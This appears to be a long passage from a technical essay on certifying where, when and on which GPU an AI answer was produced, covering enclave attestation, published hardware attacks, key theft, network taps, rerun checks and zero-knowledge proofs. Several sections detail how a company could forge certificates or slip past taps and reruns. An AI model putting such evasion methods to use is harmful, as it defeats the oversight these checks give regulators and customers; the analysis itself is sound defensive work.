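Even the upper limit depends on a complete list of accelerators. The company could attest eight GPUs and attach a ninth, so the supervisor has to count every accelerator the workload can reach and refuse to seal if any of them fails attestation. One version of Intel's client similarly returns an error if the system contains any unsupported GPU. An operator can also split an H100 into partitions for different customers. CENSUS couldn't enable partitioning in its Google test, but where a provider allows it, the certificate should state what share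 of the chip the workload had.

With a complete list, the hospital can set a rough upper limit on how much work the chips could have done. In Asad and Grunseid's test, eight B200s in confidential mode generated about 177 tokens per second for a single user and 5,717 for 128 users together. Over an eight-second seal, that is about 1,400 tokens for one user or 46,000 for all 128. Faster software would raise these numbers, and they don't include work the company did before the seal.

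A lower limit is harder to prove, because the supervisor would have to measure what the GPU did. Confidential mode disables Nvidia's tools for recording individual computations and restricts the chip's fine-grained timers, because both could leak secrets. The supervisor can still read how busy the GPU is and how much power it draws. But Asad and Grunseid found that a GPU left in a bad state by earlier programs can show 100% utilisation while doing less work.

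## The assumptions, and what happens when they fail

The supervisor sends the hospital statements of the time, the region and the list of GPUs, signed with a key that traces back to a chip maker. Noema's proposal names three conditions for trusting these statements: the supervisor's code must be honest, outsiders and the workload must be unable to corrupt it, and the host must be unable to tamper with it. The scheme also needs chip makers to protect their own secrets, which the proposal mentions only briefly, and someone to revoke leaked keys, which it doesn't mention.

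### Readable code on unreadable firmware

A measurement that matches the supervisor's published source is good evidence that the company runs that program. It's weaker evidence that the program is safe. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, points out that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct.

Noema wants the operating system around the supervisor to be open source too. But firmware starts that operating system, and outsiders can't fully check the firmware on the large clouds. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an assessment by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes the problem at two providers. Google publishes and signs the firmware for its confidential virtual machines but keeps the source private, so customers can confirm that the firmware came from Google but not what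 it does. Microsoft has published the source of the layer beneath the customer's operating system on Azure, but nobody can rebuild it and get the same bytes.

The host also supplies tables of hardware settings when a virtual machine starts. These tables can contain code, and researchers have shown that a malicious host can use them to take over the operating system inside the enclave. Google does not publish signed reference values for the tables.

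If any of this code is malicious, none of the three claims can be trusted, because whoever controls the supervisor writes them. Only the outer time window still holds, because it comes from the hospital's nonce and the public log.

### A workload that escapes

The secret workload and the supervisor share an operating system kernel, so a single kernel bug could let the workload escape its container. Because the operating system is open source, the company can search for such a bug on a private copy for as long as it likes.

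Noema's defences are a hardened operating system, standard container isolation, and measurements that continue while the system runs. Those measurements should reveal a replaced program file, but they might well miss an intruder who changes only the running supervisor's memory, because the system then loads no new file to measure.

AMD's processors offer a stronger barrier by dividing a single virtual machine into privilege levels. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe these levels as a fundamental defence against attacks on the guest's kernel. A supervisor running at a more privileged level than the operating system could protect its signing key even if the workload took over the kernel. But the supervisor would still depend on that kernel to keep the workload's connections closed, unless it also controlled the network.

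Which claims fail depends on how far the workload escapes. If it reaches the signing key, it can falsify the time, the place and the chip. If it can only open a connection during the seal, it can send the prompt to Singapore, so the attestation no longer proves where or on which chip the output was produced, but the work still happened between the two stated times.

### A host with a screwdriver

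Researchers have repeatedly broken AMD's enclaves by controlling the server's other software, in attacks such as CacheWarp, RMPocalypse and Fabricked. Shen and Qin report that AMD responded with updates that raise a version number in the attestation report. The hospital's verifier can therefore refuse a server that lacks the fixes.

Updates don't help against a host that attaches equipment to the server's memory. Researchers published three such attacks in September and October 2025:

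| Attack | Hardware affected | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to SGX-protected memory, and a way around AMD's launch measurements |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Keys that can sign false SGX and TDX reports, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

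Intel's notice on *TEE.fail* lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected, which covers the servers that run TDX. The researchers tested AMD's Zen 5. Earlier work estimated that this kind of equipment cost around $170,000, but *TEE.fail* says hobbyists can build it from second-hand parts. According to *Physical integrity*, extracting a key took about 15 minutes.

The Intel keys came from machines that Intel's verification system still rated "UpToDate", its highest status. The researchers used one of these keys to sign a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and the report passed with the same rating. A forger would replace the nonsensical measurements with the supervisor's published one, and the report would pass all seven of the hospital's checks.

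The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because a customer who received a forged certificate would see nothing unusual.

Opinions differ on how hard the attacks would be in a real data centre. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, suggests that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could carry it out without leaving a trace. *Physical integrity* calls such attacks "loud", because someone has to get equipment past guards and biometric locks, and several people would know. Both describe an intruder, but a company that attacked its own servers would control the guards.

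### AMD's different weakness

TEE.fail exposed less on AMD chips than on Intel chips. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* explains that AMD's attestation key stayed secret because AMD signs attestation reports on a separate secure processor. But any key that software uses inside the virtual machine may leak.

A supervisor with a per-process signing key is therefore vulnerable on AMD too, because that key is in the virtual machine's memory. Per-output reports avoid this because the secure processor signs them, which gives the hospital another reason to prefer them.

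Even per-output reports don't protect the sealing key, which the supervisor uses to open prompts. A company that extracts this key can read the hospital's prompt on arrival and load an answer from Singapore before requesting the seal. The claims about place and chip are then false, even though the company has forged nothing.

### What one stolen key can sign

Anyone with an attestation key and a laptop can sign any number of false certificates, for any region, time or GPU, until someone revokes the key. To read patients' details, a thief would also have to get each prompt sent to a machine under their control. Prompts sent elsewhere would stay private.

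The theft also undermines true certificates, because a regulator who learns of it can't tell the forgeries from the certificates that the real supervisor signed on that machine.

The three claims don't fail equally:

- **Time.** The outer window still holds, but the eight-second window inside it came from the supervisor's clock, so it no longer means anything.
- **Place.** Nothing shows where the work happened, because a small computer in Frankfurt could answer the landmark with a copy of the key.
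- **Chip.** TEE.fail didn't extract the GPUs' own keys, but a forged enclave report can accompany a genuine GPU report borrowed from the named H100, wherever that chip is.

### Outside the threat model

Intel and AMD don't regard these attacks as faults in their products. Intel said that its memory encryption isn't meant to protect against WireTap or Battering RAM, and that it wouldn't list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks.

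The makers couldn't fix the problem quickly. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that no update could change the part of the processor that encrypts memory. Intel's older PC chips protected memory more strongly, but Intel gave up some of that protection on servers so that enclaves could use up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 chips, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

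The makers' position is reasonable for customers who fear a hacked hypervisor or a curious administrator. *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that one company typically owns the server and runs the hypervisor, and that the design trusts this company to keep the hardware secure but not to operate the software. *Physical integrity* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google before moving to Apple, as saying that taking the host out of the trust boundary was a bad aim. In her view, the technology exists to make it too expensive for anyone to compel a cloud company to hand over customers' data.

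An inference certificate can't divide the host in this way, because it is meant to check a statement that the host may want to falsify. A company with a reason to alter its software has the same reason to open the server.

### Secrets inside the chip

Shen and Qin's own attack needs no special equipment, so the exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover it. It affects AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first to support SEV-SNP.

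Each AMD chip contains a root secret. The chip hashes this secret repeatedly to derive its attestation key, with fewer rounds for newer firmware. Because nobody can run a hash backwards, old firmware can't compute the key that newer firmware uses. A verifier who sees a signature from the newest key can therefore conclude that the newest firmware produced the signature.

Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from Milan chips using only software and the control a host normally has over a server. With the secret, they could forge reports for any firmware version. Earlier researchers had extracted the same kind of secret from AMD chips, but they needed physical access.

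AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because the attack first exploits an older flaw that AMD had already disclosed. That doesn't help the hospital much, since the older flaw is in code that nobody can change after manufacture. AMD had protected against it by giving each firmware version its own key, but the new attack defeats that protection. The hospital should reject certificates from Milan chips, whatever firmware version they report. Shen and Qin don't claim that the attack works on later generations.

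Chip makers are another possible source of leaks. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) says that the maker knows either a chip's attestation key or the secret behind it. An employee, an intruder or a government with the right legal order might therefore be able to sign as any of the maker's chips. *Physical integrity* suggests that a US national security letter, a secret demand for records, could force a maker to disclose such keys, though it calls the idea speculative. Those letters legally cover customer and billing records, so the government would probably need a different kind of order.

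A used server can also arrive with its key already stolen. On Intel machines, a factory reset gives the server a new identity, and a verifier can refuse the old one. A reset wouldn't help a Milan chip whose root secret had leaked, because the secret is part of the silicon.

### When revocation comes too late

When firmware has a flaw, its maker can publish a fix and tell verifiers to reject older versions. That doesn't work against TEE.fail, because no fixed version exists. Intel would have to revoke the certificates of individual machines, and it can do that only if it knows which machines' keys have leaked. In the hospital's case, the company is the most likely to steal the keys, and it has no reason to report itself.

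Sakurai warns that the maker may take time to act even after a report. An organisation that keeps its own list of approved machines can remove a machine from it immediately, and checking the list takes about a millisecond at most.

Some systems avoid revocation lists by issuing short-lived certificates. In *C8s*, a program can renew its certificate only by passing attestation again. This limits the damage from a stolen program key, but a thief with a stolen attestation key can forge a new report for every renewal.

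Even when revocation works, it can't recall a prompt that has already reached a compromised server. *Two-Way Confidential VMs* makes the same point about data that an authorised party has received. The revocation notice should give the probable date of the key's theft, so that a regulator can keep relying on certificates that a public log recorded before then. If nobody can estimate that date, all of the machine's certificates become doubtful.

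### Evidence of who holds the machine

Since the makers leave physical security to the owner, a verifier needs to know who the owner is. Attestation reports, or the makers' certificates that accompany them, contain an identifier unique to each processor. A forger with a stolen key can fake the measurement and the region, but not this identifier, because the maker's certificate ties the key to one chip. If the hospital accepts only processors on a trusted list, it will reject reports signed with a key from a server in someone's garage.

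The simplest list of machines comes from the cloud provider. *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations* (2025), by Flashbots, a company that runs enclave services for cryptocurrency traders, describes this approach and its main difficulty, which is that everyone has to trust the provider to list the right machines.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) use signed statements instead. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* sets out the steps:

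1. The cloud provider records the permanent identifiers of the processors it buys.
2. Each server creates a second, resettable identifier when it first starts. A document signed by Intel links the two.
3. The provider signs a statement that the server with this second identifier belongs to it.
4. The verifier checks that the identifier accompanying the attestation report matches the one in the provider's statement.

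When the provider sells a server, it resets the identifier, and the old statement no longer applies. Sakurai reports that Intel now ships POE with its attestation software, but only for SGX and TDX.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor does much the same for Intel, AMD and Arm, and lets any organisation issue the statements. Checking a statement took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The Arm test used an emulator, because no production hardware was available. AMD also lets a cloud company's servers sign their reports with a key that AMD derives for that company.

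Data centre execution assurance (DCEA), another Flashbots design, checks the host's software as well as who owns the machine. It relies on a physical or virtual TPM whose key the cloud provider has certified. The enclave puts a hash of the TPM's signing key into its attestation report. The verifier sends fresh nonces to the enclave and the TPM, then compares the parts of the start-up record that appear in both responses. A mismatch suggests the responses came from different machines. When a customer rents a whole server, the TPM also records which hypervisor started, so the verifier can detect a modified one.

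This gives the hospital more information than POE, but the provider has to expose its TPMs, and the hospital has to trust them. Sakurai cites DCEA's own measurements of about 300 milliseconds for a signed statement from a virtual TPM and 550 for a physical one.

"Proof of Cloud" is a general name for evidence of this kind. *Mind the Gap*, a short paper by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach with the same title as the Flashbots article, defines it as cryptographic proof that the hardware is in a known provider's facility. It's also the name of an alliance of blockchain projects whose members visit a data centre, confirm that a particular processor is there, and record its identifier and location in a register. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* says that several independent members have to sign off each machine.

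Such a register could provide the list that the location claim has lacked, of which processor is in which building, but it isn't ready for that use. According to *Physical integrity*, only the human inspections were operating. The alliance had not deployed its planned TPM checks or continuous monitoring, and outsiders couldn't yet search the register.

Each method moves some of the hospital's trust to a different party:

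| Evidence | Whom the hospital has to trust | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| POE or TEE Anchor | Whoever signs for the machines | Doesn't check the host's software |
| AMD's key for cloud companies | AMD and the cloud company | AMD servers only |
| DCEA | The cloud provider and the makers of its TPMs | Needs access to the provider's TPMs |
| Proof of Cloud register | The members who inspected the machine | Shows where the machine was on the day of the visit |

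The large clouds differ in whether their attestation identifies them as the provider. *Physical integrity* reports that Microsoft signs a certificate showing that a virtual machine runs in Azure. Amazon signs Nitro's attestation reports itself, so they identify the provider, but Nitro doesn't encrypt memory and wouldn't stop an Amazon insider with physical access. Google's standard TDX reports carried no Google signature, so someone could run Google's published firmware on a server at home and get a report that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

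None of this evidence shows that the custodian is honest. Flashbots points out that a dishonest provider could let an endorsed server leave the building without resetting it, or a thief could steal one. The server would keep passing attestation until its endorsement expired or the provider withdrew it. Sakurai assumes that attackers can't reach the endorsing organisation's machines. If the AI company owns the Dublin servers and signs for them itself, that assumption rules out attacks by the company, which is the party the hospital is worried about.

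### A customer, a regulator and a rival state

**The hospital has a contract.** Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach argue that POE may be enough when the parties have commercial agreements and can go to court. This works best if the AI company rents its servers from a separate cloud provider, because the company has a motive to cheat but the machines are held by a provider with little to gain from it. If the company sells its own model from its own data centres, custody evidence adds almost nothing.

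Even if a company can extract a key, the certificate is still useful because it makes cheating harder to excuse. A company that quietly moves work to Singapore could otherwise blame a routing error, but extracting a key and forging certificates is deliberate fraud, which every employee involved could expose. The savings from using idle servers abroad would rarely justify that risk.

**A regulator may be unable to rely on a contract if both parties benefit from the arrangement.** The hospital gets its discount and the company fills its Singapore servers, so their contract doesn't protect anyone else. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes certificates for secret software, recommends that a neutral third party host the enclave, because a developer that hosts its own could forge the certificates. A regulator could require this for AI services that handle patient data. It could also inspect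 the company's servers and use TEE Anchor to sign for them itself.

An inspection doesn't stop the company from opening a server the next day and extracting a key, which takes minutes. The regulator would also need tamper-evident seals or continuous monitoring, along with its powers to demand records and question staff. Without them, a certificate from a company that owns its servers can help the regulator choose what to investigate, but it shouldn't replace the investigation.

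**A rival state can't rely on the same institutions.** A Chinese agency checking a claim about a data centre in Virginia would have to assume that Washington could influence every company involved. American companies make the processors and GPUs, certify their keys and decide which keys to revoke, and an American cloud provider vouches for the machines. An American agency checking a data centre in China has more reason to trust the chip makers. But the Chinese government could take as long as it liked to extract keys from the servers, and it has authority over any local company that vouches for them.

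Noema conceded in April 2025 that the proposal doesn't withstand a motivated state, which it expects to have undisclosed ways of breaking enclaves. That concession was too narrow, because attacks published later that year show that anyone with $1,000 and physical access to a suitable server can extract what they need to forge a certificate or evade the seal. The host always has that access, so the proposal has to assume that the host won't open the server, or that a more trustworthy party has custody of it.

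The threat from states hardly matters for the hospital, because a government is unlikely to break an enclave to hide where a triage answer came from. It matters much more for Noema's larger aim of metering dangerous capabilities across borders, because governments would be among those with the most to gain from a false reading.

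## Evidence that does not depend on the chip maker's keys

To catch a certificate forged with a stolen attestation key, the hospital needs evidence that the forger couldn't produce with that key. Researchers have proposed recording the traffic on a data centre's cables, rerunning the model to see whether it gives the same answer, and having the company prove mathematically that its arithmetic is correct.

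### Recording traffic on the cables

A detailed plan for recording traffic comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system for two rival states that have agreed to limit AI but don't trust each other's chips. Several parts of the system don't exist yet.

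The plan divides a data centre into pods of, for example, a few hundred AI chips. Guards, cameras or sensors watch the site, and a pod's only connection to the outside runs through a network tap, a device that copies whatever passes along a cable. A request then goes through these steps:

1. **The tap hashes the traffic.** The prompt enters the pod and the answer leaves it through the tapped cable. The tap hashes groups of packets without interpreting them, so the record also covers file transfers, administrators' sessions and other customers' requests.
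2. **Both sides receive the hashes.** A glass splitter sends the same signal to the company and the verifier. The company recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent out nothing else.
3. **The company keeps the traffic.** It also writes a manifest stating which hashes belong to which job.
4. **The verifier later picks records at random.** The company must supply the traffic behind them and the details needed to rerun the job. If the traffic is missing or doesn't match the hashes, the company has failed the check.
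5. **Separate computers rerun the job.** At least three small clusters stand in an isolated room in the data centre. The company trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the third.
6. **The clusters compare verdicts.** A short result leaves the room only if they agree.

A cluster can do the rerun on ordinary, untrusted GPUs. A small trusted device gives them the prompt but not the answer the company claimed, then compares their answer with the claimed one. A compromised GPU therefore can't simply return the claimed answer.

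According to Cankaya, the record can tie each computation to the hardware it ran on and the time it ran. The inspectors would supply the location, because they know which building holds the tap. The record would identify the chips less precisely than the hospital's certificate does, because a tap on the pod's outer cable can't show which of several hundred chips did the work.

The timing would also be less precise. The tap sends no timestamps, because a dishonest tap could hide messages in their last digits, so each side notes when a hash arrives. The company may also delay hashes or send them in batches to remove any signal hidden in their timing. The verifier can then date the traffic only to within that delay.

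An optional test might narrow the location from a pod to a single server. A probe requests a randomly chosen piece of data that the server should hold in memory, and times the reply. Reading local memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish the two.

The tap also provides part of the seal's protection without relying on the supervisor. If the Dublin workload forwards the prompt to Singapore, both the prompt and the returning answer cross the tapped cable, and the company later has to explain that traffic. The company could still try to send a hidden signal over radio or the power line. Cankaya considers it far more realistic to hold such channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. That limit would hinder a large service run in secret,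 but a two-line triage answer could still get through in about a second.

Random checks keep the cost down. If the company misreports a fraction p of its records and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a company misreports 1% of its records, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching it, however many records there are. But if only one record in a million is false, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of picking it. The hospital would therefore have to request its own record, and the company's manifest would have to show which hashes belong to it.

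### Whether a rerun can match exactly

The MIRI plan needs the rerun to give exactly the same result. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) says this is rarely achievable in practice. It cites an experiment in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always picked the most likely next word, so random sampling played no part. The rounding differences described earlier caused this variation. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends partly on how many requests share the batch, which changes from moment to moment.

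*Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that turn text into lists of numbers for searching. At full precision, changing the batch size changed the results by about one ten-millionth. In a compressed version, the other texts in the batch changed them by up to 0.03. But repeating a full-precision run under the same conditions gave identical results.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, uses the same observation to reply to the objection. In tests of unmodified serving software on rented Nvidia GPUs, results matched to the last bit whenever the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs were the same. The number of other requests in the batch could change the result, but their contents never did. The only true randomness came from a few routines for compressed weights, in which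 parallel threads add to one total in whatever order they finish. Switching one affected model to a different routine removed the randomness.

A company that avoids such routines therefore has to record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it split the model between GPUs, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size normally changes while the server runs, and it can be stored as one whole number per step. If the server mixes new prompts with answers in progress, the company must also record their lengths.

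The verifier doesn't need the same hardware. Cankaya built an emulator that reproduces a GPU's rounding on ordinary processors. It matched every intermediate value in one of the two main building blocks of a 4-billion-parameter model on four types of Nvidia GPU. For the other block, attention, it matched all 71 million values in a test with 4,000 tokens.

This answers the objection for an operator that keeps complete records. To keep reruns exact for years, the verifier would also need every software version the operator had used, because a major update to Nvidia's libraries changed some intermediate results by 1% to 5%. The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word and include most frontier models. On H100s, it can also fail on texts under 250 tokens, because Nvidia's software sometimes uses undocumented routines for them. Rerunning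 on the same type of GPU would avoid both of the emulator's problems. Customers comparing providers that use different chips and software still can't expect exact matches, which was Karvonen and colleagues' wider concern.

### Checks that tolerate rounding

Statistical checks accept small differences and flag larger ones. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the company saves a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's activations every 32 tokens. The fingerprint covers only the 128 largest activations in the last layer, because rounding disturbs small activations more than large ones.

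The verifier feeds the finished text through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it word by word, and compares the resulting values with the company's. Computers store each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. In the usual 16-bit format, the check fails if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ by a mean of more than 10 units or a median of more than 8.

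In tests on three small models, Ong and colleagues' method, TOPLOC, detected every changed model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues object that a single threshold for all models fails to catch minor changes, such as slightly compressed weights. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC on computers whose owners the project didn't trust. The project's verifiers could check answers up to 100 times faster than the owners generated them. Owners didn't know which answers would be checked, and the project penalised owners whose answers failed.

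A dishonest company can defeat any activation fingerprint by writing whatever text it likes, running the correct model over it and saving the resulting activations. The fingerprint then matches even though the model did not generate the text.

Token-DiFR, one of two methods from Karvonen and colleagues, closes this gap by checking the choice of words. The company and the verifier share a random seed. For each possible next word, the server computes:

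total = model's score + temperature × random number from the seed

The server then picks the token with the highest total. The verifier computes the same totals and should pick the same token. If it picks a different one, the gap between the two tokens' totals measures the deviation. Honest servers and verifiers agreed on over 98% of tokens, but not all, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

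The paper's other method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations into a few numbers using a random projection that both sides know. It needs far less text but has the same gap as TOPLOC.

The table shows how much text each method needed. Karvonen and colleagues measured accuracy with a score that is 1 when the check separates honest from altered servers perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than guessing. They allowed false alarms on at most 1% of honest batches.

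| Method | Change to detect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights compressed to 4 bits | Score above 0.999 within 300 tokens |
| Token-DiFR | Key-value cache compressed to 8 bits | Reliable after roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens |
| Token-DiFR, 30-billion-parameter model, honest servers on mixed GPU types | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Not reliably detected |
| Activation-DiFR | Weights compressed to 4 bits | Score above 0.999 with 2 tokens |
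| Activation-DiFR, 30-billion-parameter model | Key-value cache compressed to 8 bits | Up to 16 to 20 tokens |

Using the same GPU type and software on both sides fixed the temperature failure, as did giving more weight to rare, large gaps.

These checks support a claim missing from the hospital's certificate, which model ran. They don't support the other claims, and TOPLOC, for example, is designed to accept results from different GPUs. A two-line answer might contain 50 tokens, too few to check with Token-DiFR on their own, so the hospital would have to pool many answers. The verifier also needs the model's weights, so a secret model requires an auditor whom the company trusts with them.

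### Inferring the chip from its rounding

Exact reruns can also give evidence about the type of chip. Nvidia's GPUs add numbers in fixed groups, and the grouping differs between generations. An A100, for instance, adds eight products to a running total at a time. GPUs also use built-in tables to approximate functions such as square roots. If the company claims to have used an H100, but only emulating an A100 reproduces its saved activations, the claim is false.

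Cankaya gives no error rate for identifying an unknown chip this way. The experiments started from known hardware and tested whether the emulator could predict its results. The number format and the attention software affected the results more than the chip type did, so a verifier would have to establish both first.

The method can't identify an individual chip. Different A100s gave identical results, even when they came from different rental companies and connected to their servers in different ways. The rounding could therefore be evidence that an output came from an H100, but not of which one or where it was, since an H100 in Singapore would leave the same trace as one in Dublin. To tell two cards of the same type apart, a verifier would need something like the physical quirks that Tee and Happel proposed measuring.

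The emulator could also help someone cheat, because anyone who can predict an H100's rounding on an ordinary processor can produce matching activations without owning an H100. Emulation would be slow enough that an eight-second limit would probably rule it out if the times were measured honestly. But a forged certificate would also contain false times, so the limit would not catch the cheat.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

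A zero-knowledge proof, which keeps the company's weights secret, establishes a statement of this form:

I know private values w for which C(x, w) = y

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and w contains the weights and all intermediate results. C is the calculation, including the model's architecture, which the leading proof systems for language models require the company to publish. The proof doesn't depend on a key inside the chip, so someone who steals an attestation key can't use it to forge a proof.

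Nothing in the equation comes from a clock or a measurement of position. The company could add "Dublin, 9:14" or "Singapore, midnight" to x, and the proof would be equally valid. Adding the hospital's nonce would show that the proof was made after the nonce was issued, but the answer could be older. The proof also doesn't show which chip was used, because the equation holds for any computer that does the arithmetic correctly.

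Cankaya's MIRI paper and Karvonen and colleagues give these proving costs, which come from other researchers' systems:

| System | Model | Cost of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML | 81 million parameters | About an hour on 128 processor cores, with a terabyte of memory |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds on one A100 for a pass over 2,048 tokens |
| zkTorch | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | About 2,646 seconds per token |

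Ong and colleagues estimated that zkLLM would need weeks for an answer of 2,000 tokens, because they counted a separate proof for every token. But if one pass covers 2,048 tokens, as Cankaya describes, the company could prove a whole finished answer in about 13 minutes, plus the time needed to prove that it chose the words correctly. One A100 could then make about 108 proofs a day. Three could make more than 300, enough for a 95% chance of catching a company that misreports 1% of its answers. Cankaya reports that zkLLM's proving time grows with roughly the square root of model size, so a model 100 times larger would take about ten times as long, if the trend holds at that size.

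Proof systems work with whole numbers, while GPUs round fractions. A proof therefore covers a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the answer, and that calculation might favour another word when two are almost tied. The difference is small. On a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, the 13-billion-parameter Llama worsened slightly, from 6.520 to 6.528. Proving the GPU's exact rounding would mean running something like Cankaya's emulator inside the proof, which is still an open problem.

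Ansari found that none of the four large providers offered such proofs, and estimated that the proofs would take five to ten more years of research. That seems a fair estimate for proving every answer from a frontier model, but proving a random sample of answers from a smaller model looks much closer.

### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how states could combine chip security with other evidence. Their working paper, from the policy research organisation RAND and others, draws on 18 expert interviews. It proposes six layers:

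| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run approved software and log their activity | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that a rival may not trust |
| Network taps | Vetted devices intercept data passing between chips, for comparison with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and other sensors show how much work the chips did, and secured computers rerun part of it | Unsolved technical problems, and probably a need for separate trusted computers |
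| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people take part in the cheating and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect their own evidence | Third parties can't easily check it |

Each of the six layers, once complete, should be able to detect violations without the others. Chip security, the first layer, could eventually leave the smallest margin of error because it records what happens inside the chip. If someone steals the chips' keys, the other five layers still work. An inference certificate belongs to the first layer and covers only declared work, whereas Baker and colleagues also want states to look for hidden data centres.

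The layers aren't fully independent, because taps and sensors both need physically secure computers to analyse what they record. An intruder who gained physical access to those computers could undermine both. Cankaya also disagrees about priorities, and recommends that researchers put much less effort into chips that rival states could both trust.

Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress, but that programmes that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They designed the scheme for projects that use thousands of chips for months. A power meter would not detect a single triage answer, but if a company regularly moved work away from Dublin, its servers there might use suspiciously little power.

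### A forged certificate from Singapore

Suppose the company extracts the attestation key from its Dublin server and has Singapore answer the hospital's prompt. It then signs a certificate that names Dublin, 9:14 and one particular H100. Suppose also that a regulator has a tap on the Dublin pod, can rerun the model the company promised, and challenges this answer specifically. The result depends on what the company used in Singapore:

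| Method | Promised model on H100s | Promised model on A100s | Smaller model on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap in Dublin | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Exact rerun with saved activations | Misses it | Catches it if the company saved the A100's activations | Catches it |
| Statistical check | Misses it | Probably misses it | Catches it, given enough text |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

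The tap works because the answer never crossed the Dublin cable at 9:14. When the regulator asks for the traffic, the company has nothing that matches the recorded hashes. The company could prepare by sending the finished answer to Dublin as a file and having the pod send it out again, but the tap would also record the file arriving. The company would then have to explain why the answer entered the pod before the model had written it. It could instead process the prompt properly in Dublin, but then it would save nothing by using Singapore.

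The exact rerun is easier to defeat. If the company used A100s, it could run the finished text through any H100 and save those activations instead. The regulator might notice that the activations came from a single pass rather than from generating the text word by word, since the two can round differently, but the company could also repeat the word-by-word steps on the H100.

The output reveals that a smaller model was used, because the promised model would rarely produce the same words. That would prove the promise about the model was broken, but it wouldn't show the regulator that the work had happened in Singapore.

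Without a tap, the most likely source of that information is an employee who took part in the fraud. A whistleblower could expose all three versions of the forgery, including the one that no rerun or proof would detect.
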